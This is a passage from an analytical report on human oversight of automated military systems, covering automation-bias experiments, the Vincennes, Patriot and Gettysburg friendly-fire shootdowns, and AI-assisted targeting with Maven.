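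AI could extend the problem to staff work. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports new research suggesting that people who rely on AI for a task can become worse at doing it themselves. It also quotes Admiral Pierre Vandier, one of NATO's two top commanders, who wants AI users to stay able to criticise its output. Nobody has yet shown how quickly or how far a military analyst's judgement would decline.

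### Bad advice and missing warnings

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system despite contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on false advice (an *error of commission*) or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it (an *error of omission*).

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed that people using an automated aid can miss events it fails to report and follow its recommendations when they are wrong. Students did a simulated flying task in which they had to watch several gauges. The gauges were always right, and the students had been told so. Some students also had a computer aid that usually told them when something needed attention. When the aid failed to mention an event, these students missed it 41% of the time, while students without an aid missed the same events 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the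 gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it in about 65% of cases.

The omission result is more striking because the students without a computer could do the task. Those with one relied on it instead of looking for themselves. Telling people to question every alarm wouldn't solve this, since the events the students missed had no alarm.

If an aid is right 99% of the time and each check takes a minute, it can be sensible to skip some checks. Reliance becomes a bias when it exceeds what the machine's accuracy and the consequences of an error justify. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more errors from over-reliance with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

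### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier can give mostly false alarms if real threats are rare. Suppose an air-defence system tracks 1,000 aircraft, of which 10 are hostile. It flags 99% of the hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 2% of the others:

true alarms = 0.99 × 10 = 9.9

false alarms = 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

share of alarms that are right = 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 19.8) = one third

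The system classifies 98% of all tracks correctly, but if only one aircraft in 1,000 were hostile, just one alarm in 21 would be right. A supervisor who took 98% to be the chance that an alarm is right would trust alarms far too much.

The supervisor has to reject most of the alarms without rejecting the real ones. The table uses an assumed accuracy of 90% for a careful check, whether the aircraft is hostile or harmless.

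| What the supervisor does | Hostile aircraft attacked | Other aircraft attacked | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every alarm | 9.9 | 19.8 | 33% |
| Checks half the alarms and approves the rest | 9.4 | 10.9 | 46% |
| Checks every alarm | 8.9 | 2.0 | 82% |
| Rejects every alarm | 0 | 0 | None made |

Careful checking prevents about 18 attacks on harmless aircraft but lets one more hostile aircraft through. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the hostile aircraft might do. A supervisor who rejected every alarm would be right two times out of three but would provide no defence.

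The 90% figure is also optimistic unless the supervisor has independent evidence. If a faulty radio signal leads the software to classify an airliner as hostile, a supervisor who sees only the software's summary of that signal will probably make the same mistake.

Errors of omission are even harder to catch. The system leaves about 970 tracks unflagged, and on average only 0.1 of them is hostile. The supervisor's task resembles Mackworth's clock test, but the signal is far rarer, and finding one hostile aircraft would mean examining about 9,700 unflagged tracks.

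Better software helps a great deal. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.2% of harmless aircraft, there would be two false alarms instead of 20, and 83% of alarms would be correct. Even a supervisor who approved everything would then do about as well as the careful supervisor in the table. But supervisors would also have more reason to stop checking, because the alarms would usually be correct.

### Online volunteers and West Point cadets

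*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024) tested how people use AI advice in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

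Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, rose to 25% for those with some, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge producing too much confidence. Telling people their adviser had been extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

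These figures measure reliance better than bias, because changing an answer can correct a mistake as well as cause one. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds without time pressure, when guessing would give 2.5. They therefore had little to lose by following advice. Only 25 participants reached the top of the knowledge scale by answering both quiz questions about AI correctly.

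In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the civilians about 18%. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, background in AI, and attitudes to AI. The unadjusted figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower, apparently because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

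The cadets also paid more attention to how well their adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference, and both results are roughly what one would want from a good supervisor.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets may also have done better because West Point selects its students, and these cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the survey three years later, after chatbots had become common, which may have helped. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but it can't remove every difference between the groups. Background in AI did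 not predict who followed wrong advice in this comparison, which fits poorly with both the earlier curve and the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets.

### Too little trust

A supervisor can also reject good advice, which researchers call *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) found that people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use its forecasts, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In the base-rate example, a supervisor with this aversion would reject some of the ten real alarms because most of the others were false.

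The West Point study provides little evidence of how common this is. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. But they seem to have counted every easier round with AI advice, because the cadets' total of 516 rounds is close to the 524 that the design would produce. If so, they counted cadets as rejecting correct advice even when the cadets had answered correctly at first, received advice that agreed with them and kept their answer. Kahn and colleagues do caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in themselves rather than because they distrust the AI.

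Stronger evidence of caution about AI comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting. In two experiments, a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel decided whether to approve strikes. They were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI system than from human intelligence officers. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) says they were especially reluctant when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

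This result counts against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer suggests. But the comparison shows only which source participants preferred, not whether their decisions were right. Being warier of the AI was a mistake only if the AI was at least as reliable as the officers. Participants might also have approved too many strikes from both sources, which the comparison would not reveal.

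It is also unclear whether more detail always helps. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation and less aversion. But Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely. An explanation should raise approval of good recommendations and lower approval of bad ones, so a proper test would include both.

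Surveys also suggest that senior officers' trust in AI is conditional. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which randomly varied the features of hypothetical AI systems to measure how each affected trust. Officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when it had a non-lethal purpose, was precise, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. An earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), reports that service members generally questioned the merits of teaming with AI in a hypothetical war against a strong opponent.

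How much people say they trust AI may not predict how much they rely on it, though. The West Point cadets and the civilians reported similar average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. An army that wants to know whether its officers rely on AI too much should observe them using it, not just survey them.

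### Can these participants stand in for trained crews?

How well these findings apply to military supervisors depends on the mechanism. Vigilance research began with trained aircrew whose lives could depend on finding submarines, and laboratories then reproduced their problem with volunteers, so it is reasonable to expect the same problem in military supervisors, though the decline may not be exactly 10%. The finding that students missed warnings on a simulated flight is weaker evidence, because professional pilots have stronger habits of checking the gauges.

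Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public was a suitable sample for studying AI advice, since they saw no reason to expect people who identify aircraft for a living to do it differently. The West Point results count against this, because the cadets were much better at the task and much less likely to follow bad advice. But the cadets were students, not professionals. They answered a 12-minute survey for a small amount of course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed it. The Israeli participants and their equipment were closer to real users and real systems, but the participants still knew that no one would die if they made a mistake.

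The biggest difference may be the operator's experience with the AI before it makes an error. Half the advice in the aircraft task was wrong, and a typical cadet received advice only about four times, so participants had little chance to build trust in the AI. A crew in service might see thousands of correct classifications before a dangerous false one, possibly late in a long shift and with only seconds to react. Since people check less when an aid is consistently accurate, the cadets' 8% probably understates how often a crew would follow bad advice in those conditions. The aircraft task also could not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

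A more realistic experiment would have working crews use their own system for a full watch, with a few errors planted among hundreds of correct decisions. Some errors would be false alarms, and others would be threats the system failed to flag.

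## Why have Aegis and Patriot crews shot down the wrong aircraft?

The experiments on supervision put no lives at risk, but crews of two highly automated American air-defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, have had to make similar judgements in combat. At least four times, they have shot down the wrong aircraft. The first was an Iranian airliner in 1988. The others were all cases of *fratricide*, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces, and brought down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003 and another Navy fighter in 2024. The first three shootdowns killed 293 people.

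The machine's role in these errors varied. Patriot's computers twice displayed a threat that did not exist, while Aegis tracked the airliner correctly but its crew got the facts wrong.

### How Aegis and Patriot engage a target

Aegis is the combination of radar, computers, displays and weapons that defends US cruisers and destroyers. When its radar detects an object, its computers open a *track*, a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. The ship shares its tracks with other ships and aircraft over radio data links. For *identification friend or foe* (IFF), the ship sends coded radio queries, which a friendly aircraft's equipment answers automatically. A correct answer is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a friendly aircraft may fail to answer because its equipment is broken or switched off.

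People in the combat information centre, not Aegis, work out what type of aircraft the system is tracking, using the track, IFF and anything else they know. On the cruiser Vincennes in 1988, operators then had to assign a radar to guide the missile, select a weapon and order the engagement, and the captain had to turn a firing key. Crews can load rules that make Aegis label a track or sound an alert when the track meets set conditions. In its most automatic mode, Aegis can fire on such a track unless someone stops it. In both Aegis shootdowns, however, the captain made the decision to fire.

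Patriot does a similar job on land. Its radar finds an object and its computer classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on radar transmissions. The crew of a battery, the unit with the radar and launchers, adds what it knows from outside and decides whether the object is hostile and whether the rules allow it to fire. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The crew's role depends on two settings, the system's mode and the state of the launchers:

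| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Cannot fire | Fires only if an operator authorises it (in the loop) |
| Automatic | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it (on the loop) |

An operator can also abort a missile in flight.

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and radar tracks are harder to interpret. Its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step, so crews switched to it against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. The apparent success led the Army to rely on it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly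 aircraft.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The Airbus left 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used, and its course led towards the ship. Seven minutes after takeoff, Captain William Rogers fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

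Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigators compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Their findings, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), show how far the two diverged:

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | One code, of a type that airliners and military aircraft both use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
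| Altitude 15 miles from the ship | About 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet, according to one operator |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | 7,000 to 8,000 feet, or 10,000 and descending |
| Speed in the last two minutes | 371 to 385 knots | 445 and 450 knots, according to two operators |
| Route | Inside a 20-mile-wide civilian airway | Veering off its route to attack |

The F-14 label seems to have come from one stray signal. An operator had aimed an IFF query at the area around Bandar Abbas and had to move it by hand to follow the departing aircraft. He probably didn't move it, and picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14, and another operator put that label on the large display. One officer told Rogers the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers acknowledged this, but nobody else in the room disputed the label.

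The reports of a dive are harder to explain. The petty officer who relayed information about aircraft read the altitude correctly at 15 miles. He then began to report that it was falling, using every gap on a crowded internal channel and eventually shouting. His own console showed a steady climb, and the warnings his shipmates were reading out by radio gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000.

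Medical specialists suggested *scenario fulfilment*, in which people convinced they know what is happening reject information that does not fit. A mix-up between two track numbers may also have contributed. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, but this was replaced by 4131 when the frigate Sides reported the same aircraft under that number. A British ship then used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. About two minutes before the launch, someone on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the speeds two operators remembered for the airliner. The mix-up could explain some of the false reports, but the investigators never reconciled those reports with the data.

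The displays made the mistake harder to catch. The senior officers' four large screens could not show altitude. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his air-warfare officer, who could have read the altitude on the console in front of him but did not look. The officer who should have provided a second check had not finished qualifying for his post. When he tried to order the engagement, he repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons and got a message to select a weapon.

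Two senior reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and had not answered warnings, and an F-14 at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both men thought Rogers had acted reasonably given what he had been told. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the Navy planned no disciplinary action.

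Crowe himself had at first given the public a false account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he said the aircraft was outside its normal corridor and diving at more than 500 miles an hour. He was probably repeating what the crew believed, since their figure of 450 knots is about 520 miles an hour.

Some critics, including David Carlson, who commanded the frigate Sides, blamed Rogers's aggressiveness more than confusion in the control room. Fogarty's findings lend this some support, because the Vincennes entered Iranian waters while chasing the gunboats. The Sides was about 18 miles away and had no Aegis system, but one of its officers tracked the same aircraft and judged it no threat, partly because it was sending out no fighter radar signals. Others in the frigate's control room were shouting that it was a commercial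 flight. Their job was easier, since the aircraft was not coming towards them and nobody was shooting at them, but they show that a crew with a less capable system could judge the aircraft correctly at the time.

The Vincennes shootdown is a clear example of the usability gap because the ship's computers held information that could have saved the airliner, but the crew, in its first battle, failed to retrieve it.

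### The Tornado and the F-18, 2003

Before the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had learned to trust the system too much. Earlier tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the developers did not fully correct these faults and that operators' training did not cover them.

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile. British investigators later concluded that the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had probably failed, so it did not respond to the battery's query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The rules allowed them to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and they fired, killing both airmen.

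Commanders reacted by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. This was supposed to give people a chance to check a target again. But it also meant that readying the launchers would let a system in automatic mode fire on its own, which was easy to miss.

Hawley describes what happened next, on 2 April:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.
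2. The officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted to prepare to fire, not to fire.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The officer either did not know this or forgot it.
4. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired at the false track.
5. The interceptor switched on its own radar seeker near the predicted meeting point. There was no ballistic missile there, but there was an F-18, and the interceptor hit it and killed the pilot.

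In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done what the officer intended. Under the standby rule, the decision to fire depended on a command that sounded like preparation instead of one that everyone recognised as an order to fire. Better training might have helped the officer remember the mode, but a warning that ready launchers would fire immediately would have helped any officer in that position.

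An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thinks this judgment was hindsight. The crew believed it was shooting at a ballistic missile and did what the Army had trained it to do.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get that approval, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to launch no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

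Accounts of Patriot's record in 2003 differ because they count different things. Hawley counts 11 engagements by US units, of which nine stopped ballistic missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Hawley's later paper describes all 11 as engagements of ballistic missiles, which is slightly imprecise because Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Some accounts count three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot because they include an American F-16 that fired at a Patriot radar after the radar locked on to it.

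The 18% is the share of Patriot launches that were mistakes, not the share of detected friendly aircraft that Patriot attacked. Coalition aircraft flew roughly 40,000 sorties in the war, and Patriot shot down about one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. That rate is closer to the risk that a pilot faced, though many of those flights never came near a battery.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Super Hornet fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first crew saw the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. The second crew tried to outrun the other missile, which passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

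The Navy released its investigation a year later. Hours before the shootdown, the strike group had carried out its first attacks on the Houthis in Yemen, who replied with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The cruiser was responsible for the group's air defence, but several things had left its control room with a poor picture of the sky:

- *IFF.* The equipment had suffered intermittent faults for weeks, such as showing out-of-date replies. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the people on watch did not know it was failing.
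- *Data link.* Link 16, which would have shown the fighters' positions, had been unreliable for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening.
- *Radar.* A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, which had to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before it fired. An airborne radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own set.
- *Handover.* The watch was changing as the fighters came back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators were unaware of the IFF fault.

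The fighters showed up as unknown contacts. The crew thought that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, and took these for cruise missiles.

Lack of practice together made this worse. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the Navy had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days because it lacked a refuelling ship. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave or how they would return. The article also says that no mechanical failure contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with the IFF and radar faults it describes.

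Investigators put most of the blame on the captain, Justin Hodges. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to him. They also found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him recover. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* says the investigators also faulted people up and down the chain of command for missing warning signs and relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

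The failure went beyond the Gettysburg. One of the targeted airmen radioed, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. Another officer took over the Gettysburg in January 2025. The Navy says it held people accountable but has not said how. An official told reporters that the measures could have included making sailors requalify for their watch, according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*.

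By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had started 15 training initiatives. An official told The War Zone that the IFF problem had affected other types of ship as well as cruisers, and that engineers had worked to correct the software. These efforts don't show how much better crews now are at recognising their own aircraft or noticing that IFF has failed.

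### Were the weapons fully automatic in practice?

Drawing on experience with Patriot, Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, because people control a machine only if they can recognise when it is wrong. To do that, they need to know how it classifies objects, when it tends to fail and what other evidence to check. A crew without this knowledge will approve what the screen shows.

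The claim can be written as a simple sum:

wrong attacks = machine's errors × share of them the crew misses + errors the crew adds

In Hawley's diagnosis, poor training pushes the share that the crew misses towards 100%. The second part of the sum is a separate problem, and the four cases divide between the two:

| Case | Source of the wrong identification | Who or what released the missile | Fit with the diagnosis |
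|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The crew; the Aegis track was correct | The captain | Poor |
| Tornado | Patriot's classification | The crew, which accepted it | Good |
| F-18 | A false track in Patriot | Automatic mode, after an order to ready the launchers | Good, though the controls were also confusing |
| Gettysburg | The crew, with IFF and the data link failing | The captain | Partial |

The evidence is strongest for Patriot. After 1991 the Army shortened operators' training and put less experienced people in its crews. Official inquiries quoted by Hawley described a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training built on "rote drills". The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Operators who have only rehearsed the correct sequence of buttons have no reason to suspect that the system has mistaken a Tornado for an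 incoming missile.

On the Vincennes, a more automatic system might have spared the airliner. One of the rules loaded into Aegis that day labelled fast, high-flying tracks as assumed enemies, but only above 1,150 knots, three times the airliner's speed. It was the crew who mistakenly identified the plane as an F-14 and reported that it was diving. Training might still have prevented the shootdown by teaching the air-warfare officer to check an alarming report against his console, but that training would have had to guard against the crew's errors rather than the machine's.

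The Gettysburg case falls in between. The ship's crew relied on a system that was failing to recognise friendly aircraft, much as the students in the automation-bias experiment relied on an aid that failed to flag a problem. But the system's failure only left the aircraft unidentified. The crew judged them to be cruise missiles, and the captain decided to act on that judgement.

Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for this work would be, and thinks people are generally very poor at it. If he is right, even a well-trained crew may miss many of the machine's errors, and the Army's neglect of training explains less of what went wrong. To find out how much less, researchers would have to compare well-trained and poorly trained crews facing the same false tracks.

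### Faulty equipment, commanders and hindsight

Broken equipment is the most obvious alternative explanation. The Tornado's silent IFF, the false track in April 2003 and the Gettysburg's faults all gave crews bad information, so some of the resulting loss falls outside the usability gap as this report defines it. Even a perfect crew might have fired at an aircraft with a silent IFF, given a firm classification and one minute to decide. Faulty equipment explains much less of what happened on the Vincennes, where analysts found the Aegis data unusually good.

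But the unreliable IFF was more dangerous because the Gettysburg's new watch didn't know about it. If they had known, they could have inferred almost nothing from the absence of a friendly reply, and they would have had reason to ask the carrier which aircraft were still in the air. Somebody on the ship did know, but the organisation had not passed the information on, so it is responsible for this part of the failure.

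Before any launch, commanders had also made decisions that narrowed their crews' choices or made their jobs harder. In 1988 the regional task force told ships to label every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The Army chose to use automatic mode in airspace full of friendly aircraft, although Hawley had warned against it in 1992. The Navy sent the Gettysburg into combat with a strike group it had hardly trained with. According to the American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025), the cruiser was also the first ship to emerge from a troubled modernisation programme that had lasted years. A better crew might still have made up for any of these decisions.

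Hindsight can bias judgments of all four cases, because investigators can replay the data second by second and already know which track mattered. One safeguard is to ask what people thought at the time. The officer on the Vincennes who suggested a commercial aircraft, and the crew of the Sides, show that the aircraft could have been identified correctly in 1988. The Washington Times quotes the Gettysburg investigation as finding "multiple data points" that should have identified the fighters as friendly, but it is less clear that anyone on board put them together in time. In the F-18 case, nobody in the control station appears to have suspected that the ballistic missile did not exist.

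Hawley's diagnosis is less open to this objection than most. The 1992 paper described the risks of automatic air defence 11 years before the shootdowns, and one of the Army's lead technical investigators later said it had predicted everything that happened. But one warning that came true doesn't show how reliable such warnings are, because nobody kept a list of similar warnings about systems that went on to work well.

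### Successful defence and mistakes by pilots

These failures should be weighed against the attacks the same systems stopped. By the time the Gettysburg fired on the Super Hornets, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times in just over a year, according to Air Force Times. More than 30 American surface warships took part in the fighting. Two missiles fired at friendly aircraft are few by comparison. Patriot successfully engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003 and may have saved many more lives than it took.

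Holding fire can also be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship never fired in its own defence. The Navy then told its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attack before firing. The Vincennes arrived a year later under those rules.

Still, stopping many missiles does not show that a crew is good at recognising friendly aircraft. Measuring that would require a count of the friendly aircraft that crews tracked and correctly left alone, including those they nearly attacked, and no such count is available for the Red Sea. The Gettysburg's third target, which it did not shoot at, is known only because investigators were already looking into the other two.

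Pilots who fire their own weapons make the same kind of mistake. In 2026 piloted aircraft caused friendly-fire incidents involving F-15Es over Kuwait and an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. This can happen even when pilots can see the target. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Russian-built Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing 26 people. IFF had not identified the helicopters as friendly, and the crew of a radar aircraft that was supposed to coordinate the flights did not intervene.

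Fratricide can therefore happen without an automated weapon, and removing the automation from Patriot or Aegis would not have removed the risk. Whether automation raises the risk is a separate question. Answering it would require knowing how many times pilots and air-defence crews each had to identify an aircraft, and what share of those identifications were wrong. Pilots can sometimes fly closer for another look, which missile crews cannot do, but pilots cannot stop ballistic missiles. Because the two groups face decisions of different difficulty, a raw count of their mistakes would not settle the question.

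### What recurred from 1988 to 2024

In every case the crew had good reason to expect an attack. The Vincennes crew had received intelligence warnings of an Iranian operation around the Fourth of July, Patriot crews in 2003 were waiting for ballistic missiles, and the Houthis had just fired on the Gettysburg's group. The crews then mistook ambiguous information for the threat they expected, and they had little time to correct the impression. Rogers had less than a minute to make his final decision, about as long as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

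A less obvious pattern is that people did not know what state their own system was in. On the Vincennes, an operator's IFF query was probably still pointing at the airport. In April 2003, the officer who readied the launchers did not realise that the batteries would fire by themselves. On the Gettysburg, the new watch thought IFF was working. In 2017, the crew of the destroyer John S. McCain similarly lost track of which console controlled the steering. In each case the crew could have understood the situation outside and still made a serious mistake.

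Crews also found it hard to challenge a mistaken belief once it had spread. After the 1988 shootdown, Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm important reports, such as a change in altitude, especially when the captain was about to fire. Navy investigators found a similar problem on another Aegis cruiser, the Gettysburg, which fired on its own side in 2024. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup" as one of the three main factors that led to the firing.

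## What has happened when AI proposes the targets?

Aegis and Patriot crews had about a minute to judge something flying towards them. Staff who use AI to choose targets on the ground often have days, because a building doesn't move. But they may know the building only from a file that other people compiled, some of it years earlier.

The evidence about AI targeting is weaker than the evidence about the shootdowns. The Pentagon published what the Vincennes's computers recorded, but most of what outsiders know about AI targeting comes from journalists and anonymous officials.

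### How Maven produces a target

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone footage with AI. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after protests, and the software company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports in one display. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon made the system a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding, and that it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

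Maven uses computer vision, trained on large numbers of drone images, to mark objects such as vehicles in new pictures. It also uses a language model, which was Anthropic's Claude at the start of the Iran war, to scan and summarise documents. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that, before the war, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Maven can also help staff choose the weapon.

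A target that the military selects in advance passes through roughly these stages:

| Stage | What happens | What a person can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or an analyst marks an object in an image | Whether the label fits the picture |
| Database entry | An agency takes responsibility for the site's record | Whether the record is still true |
| Proposal | Maven suggests the site, with coordinates and a priority | Whether separate evidence shows a military use |
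| Legal review | Military lawyers study the proposal | Whether the law allows an attack |
| Final review | Analysts look again, usually 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Whether anything has changed |
| Approval | A commander, usually a three-star officer, decides | Whether the earlier checks took place |
| Damage assessment | Analysts study the result | Whether the strike hit the right thing |

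The value of having several people check a target depends on whether they use different evidence. Suppose four reviewers each catch 90% of mistaken targets. If their errors are unrelated, only one mistake in 10,000 gets past all four. But if they all read the same out-of-date record, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the last three will add very little protection.

### What Maven speeds up

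Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. He said in March 2026 that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours or days "into seconds", and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. He gave no measurements to support this.

The best-known staffing figure comes from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It reported that about 20 people using Maven at the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could roughly match the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study compared exercises with a war, so the true reduction in staff may be smaller, but even a tenth of the reported reduction would be considerable.

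Neither figure shows that the targets were right. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly and human analysts 84%. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. The test also covered only part of a targeting decision, because recognising a building doesn't establish who uses it.

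### How long can a reviewer spend on each target?

On the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck about 1,000 targets, as Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recounts from Bloomberg's reporting. The time available for a last look at each one is simple to work out:

time per target = reviewers on duty × time available ÷ number of targets

| Reviewers on duty | If they have 24 hours | If they have 48 hours |
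|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | Just under 3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 42 | 1 hour | 2 hours |

These figures assume round-the-clock staffing, so keeping ten reviewers on duty takes about 30 people working eight-hour shifts. Requiring two people to check each target would halve the time available for each check.

Nobody has published the number of reviewers, and the 86 seconds is not an estimate of actual review time. Many of the targets had probably been reviewed long before. The United States had been compiling target lists for a possible war with Iran for decades, and Israel's army says the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites for this one. Ten people working eight-hour days could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in two and a half working weeks. Reviewers could therefore have checked the targets properly despite the pace of the strikes, provided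 they did so beforehand.

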